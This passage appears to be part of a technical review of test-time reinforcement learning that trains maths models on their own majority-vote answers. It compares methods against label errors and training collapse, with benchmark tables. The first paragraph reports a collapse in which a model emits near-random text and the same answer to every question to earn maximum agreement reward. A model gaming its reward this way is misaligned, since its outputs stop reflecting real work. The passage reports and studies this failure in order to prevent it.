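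Longer training can reverse the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in a similar way on DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems. Accuracy on other tests peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while training with the true answers continued to improve the model. Agreement among the samples rose sharply as accuracy fell. The model eventually produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the maximum reward because all the samples match. The researchers suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training.

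Training a model on its own most frequent answers often becomes unstable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained several models this way for longer, and only a maths-specialized model working on maths remained stable.

Sharing parameters across questions helps with wrongly labelled ones, but it may also spread harmful changes. Peize Ding (2026) reports in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that collapse appears only when training uses many problems. In experiments with a small model, removing the direction of change shared by the problems prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

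### A wrong mode or an unlucky sample

A label can be wrong because the model's mode is wrong, or because the sample happened to favor a different answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these causes for questions with two possible answers. If $V$ is the probability that the sampled winner differs from the mode, the probability of a wrong label is

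$$U=\begin{cases}V & \text{if the mode is correct,}\\ 1-V & \text{if the mode is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

$V$ shrinks as the number of samples grows, so more samples make labels more likely to be correct when the mode is correct and less likely to be correct when the mode is wrong, as in the earlier example with a wrong answer at 55%.

Counting votes cannot show whether the most frequent answer is wrong, so the PC-Dr.DPO method addresses only sampling noise. It pairs responses that give the chosen answer with responses that do not, and trains the model to prefer the former. When the leading answer's share of the votes is low, the method gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in this order, which limits the size of the update.

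The effect can be modest. Suppose a question has two pairs, and the model favors the chosen answer with probability 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. If the leading share drops from 90% to 30%, the first pair's weight rises from 60% to 76% of the total, but the limit on the size of the update falls by only about 18%, so a weak label still has considerable influence.

The researchers tested five models on six benchmarks, drawing 32 samples per question. They report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Of those 24, it was strictly better in 18, tied in four, and collapsed along with all the others in two. It never beat the best existing method on AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark for these models, where wrong modes are probably the main problem.

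With Qwen2.5-3B, PC-Dr.DPO scored 45.8% on AMC. Replacing its adjustable weighting with a constant reduced the score to 42.0%. The method also uses recent changes in the model's probabilities to choose labels, and choosing them by a plain vote instead reduced the score to 44.6%.

One collapse resembled the bicycle example. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced labels that were almost always wrong, yet the leading answer's average share approached 100% as accuracy fell to zero.

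### Rewarding the whole distribution

In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Huang and Li (2026) reward each answer according to its vote share. Their method, DARE, increases the reward for answers whose reasoning has lower token entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next word. It also adds a bonus for uncommon answers with low uncertainty and removes answers whose adjusted share is very small.

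In the bicycle example, before these adjustments, a sample that answers 45 gets a reward of 0.30, one that answers 25 gets 0.25, and the others get 0.05 each. The average reward is 0.175, so training makes both 45 and 25 more likely, though it favors 45.

Adjusting for uncertainty could put 25 ahead of 45. On AIME 2024, Yan and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.208 for correct responses from Qwen2.5-3B and 0.288 for incorrect ones. With those values, 25 would get 0.32 and 45 would get 0.27. But those averages combine different questions, so if easy questions produce less uncertain text, the difference may not help to choose between answers to the same question.

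The table compares DARE with Zuo and colleagues' method. The averages cover five benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2024, vote | AIME 2024, DARE | Average, vote | Average, DARE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.0% | 26.3% | 46.6% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 47.8% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.2% | 41.7% | 54.5% | 55.4% |

The averages for the two smallest models are calculated from the individual scores, because the paper's printed averages are two points too high. The gains are the same with either set of averages. The larger models have smaller gains.

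Using the whole distribution explains only part of the improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 16.6% on AIME 2024 when trained with the basic distribution reward, 0.8 points higher than when trained with the vote. Adding the bonus and removing rare answers raised the score to 19.8%.

A bonus's effect can also depend on the order of the calculation. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), one bonus prevented collapse when added before the rewards were normalized, but every run collapsed when it was added afterwards.

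### Training only on labels above a threshold

Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, rewards the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. One of Argentina's two routes to a first-round win similarly combines a minimum share below one half with a required lead. In the bicycle example, the answer 45 fails both conditions, so SCRL does not reward it in the first round.

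SCRL can still train the model on a question without a clear leading answer. It penalizes answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and above-average uncertainty. The table shows how the threshold and the penalties affected Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training method | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain plurality labels | 2.6% | 39.4% |
| SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| SCRL without the threshold | 3.9% | 41.8% |
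| SCRL without the penalties | 1.2% | 37.7% |

The threshold helped on the harder test and made almost no difference on the easier one. But without the penalties, SCRL did worse than training on every plurality winner. A strict filter leaves few rewards on hard questions, so the model needs something else to learn from. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so these differences are uncertain.

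For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raising the minimum share from 25% to 37.5% increased accuracy on AIME 2025 from 19.0% to 22.8% and on AMC from 66.6% to 67.5%. Raising the required lead from 12.5 to 25 points left accuracy on AIME 2025 nearly unchanged but lowered it on AMC from 68.5% to 65.6%. The researchers did not report results for a 50% minimum share.

On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% when trained with SCRL, compared with 31.6% when trained on plain plurality labels. The researchers think that the model knew too little physics and that different forms of the same answer split the vote, so too few answers passed the threshold. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain plurality training peaked at 14.5% on Minerva and then declined, while SCRL reached 41.6%. That comparison tests the whole method, so parts of SCRL other than the threshold may have contributed to the gain.

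Shafayat and colleagues provide more direct evidence about collapse. When they trained a model only on the third of the DAPO questions with the highest leading shares, it did not collapse during three passes through the data. At their usual 16 questions per update, that is about 1,090 updates, well beyond the point where accuracy had peaked on the full set. But this filter excludes many of the hard questions that a model might learn the most from.

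Filtering individual responses has produced mixed results. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers with middling vote shares were the least predictable. Its filter kept some of the responses that matched the label and, from the rest, those with the rarest answers. Used alone, this filter changed average accuracy over three maths tests from 45.9% to 46.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 40.3% to 40.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 35.3% to 38.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

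No threshold can stop training from reinforcing a wrong answer that the model's samples already strongly agree on. Labels from other models may help if those models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, training Qwen2.5-1.5B on its own plurality winners raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 1.5 points. Training on the consensus of other models raised it by 4.5 points, and training on the true answers raised it by 5.5 points.
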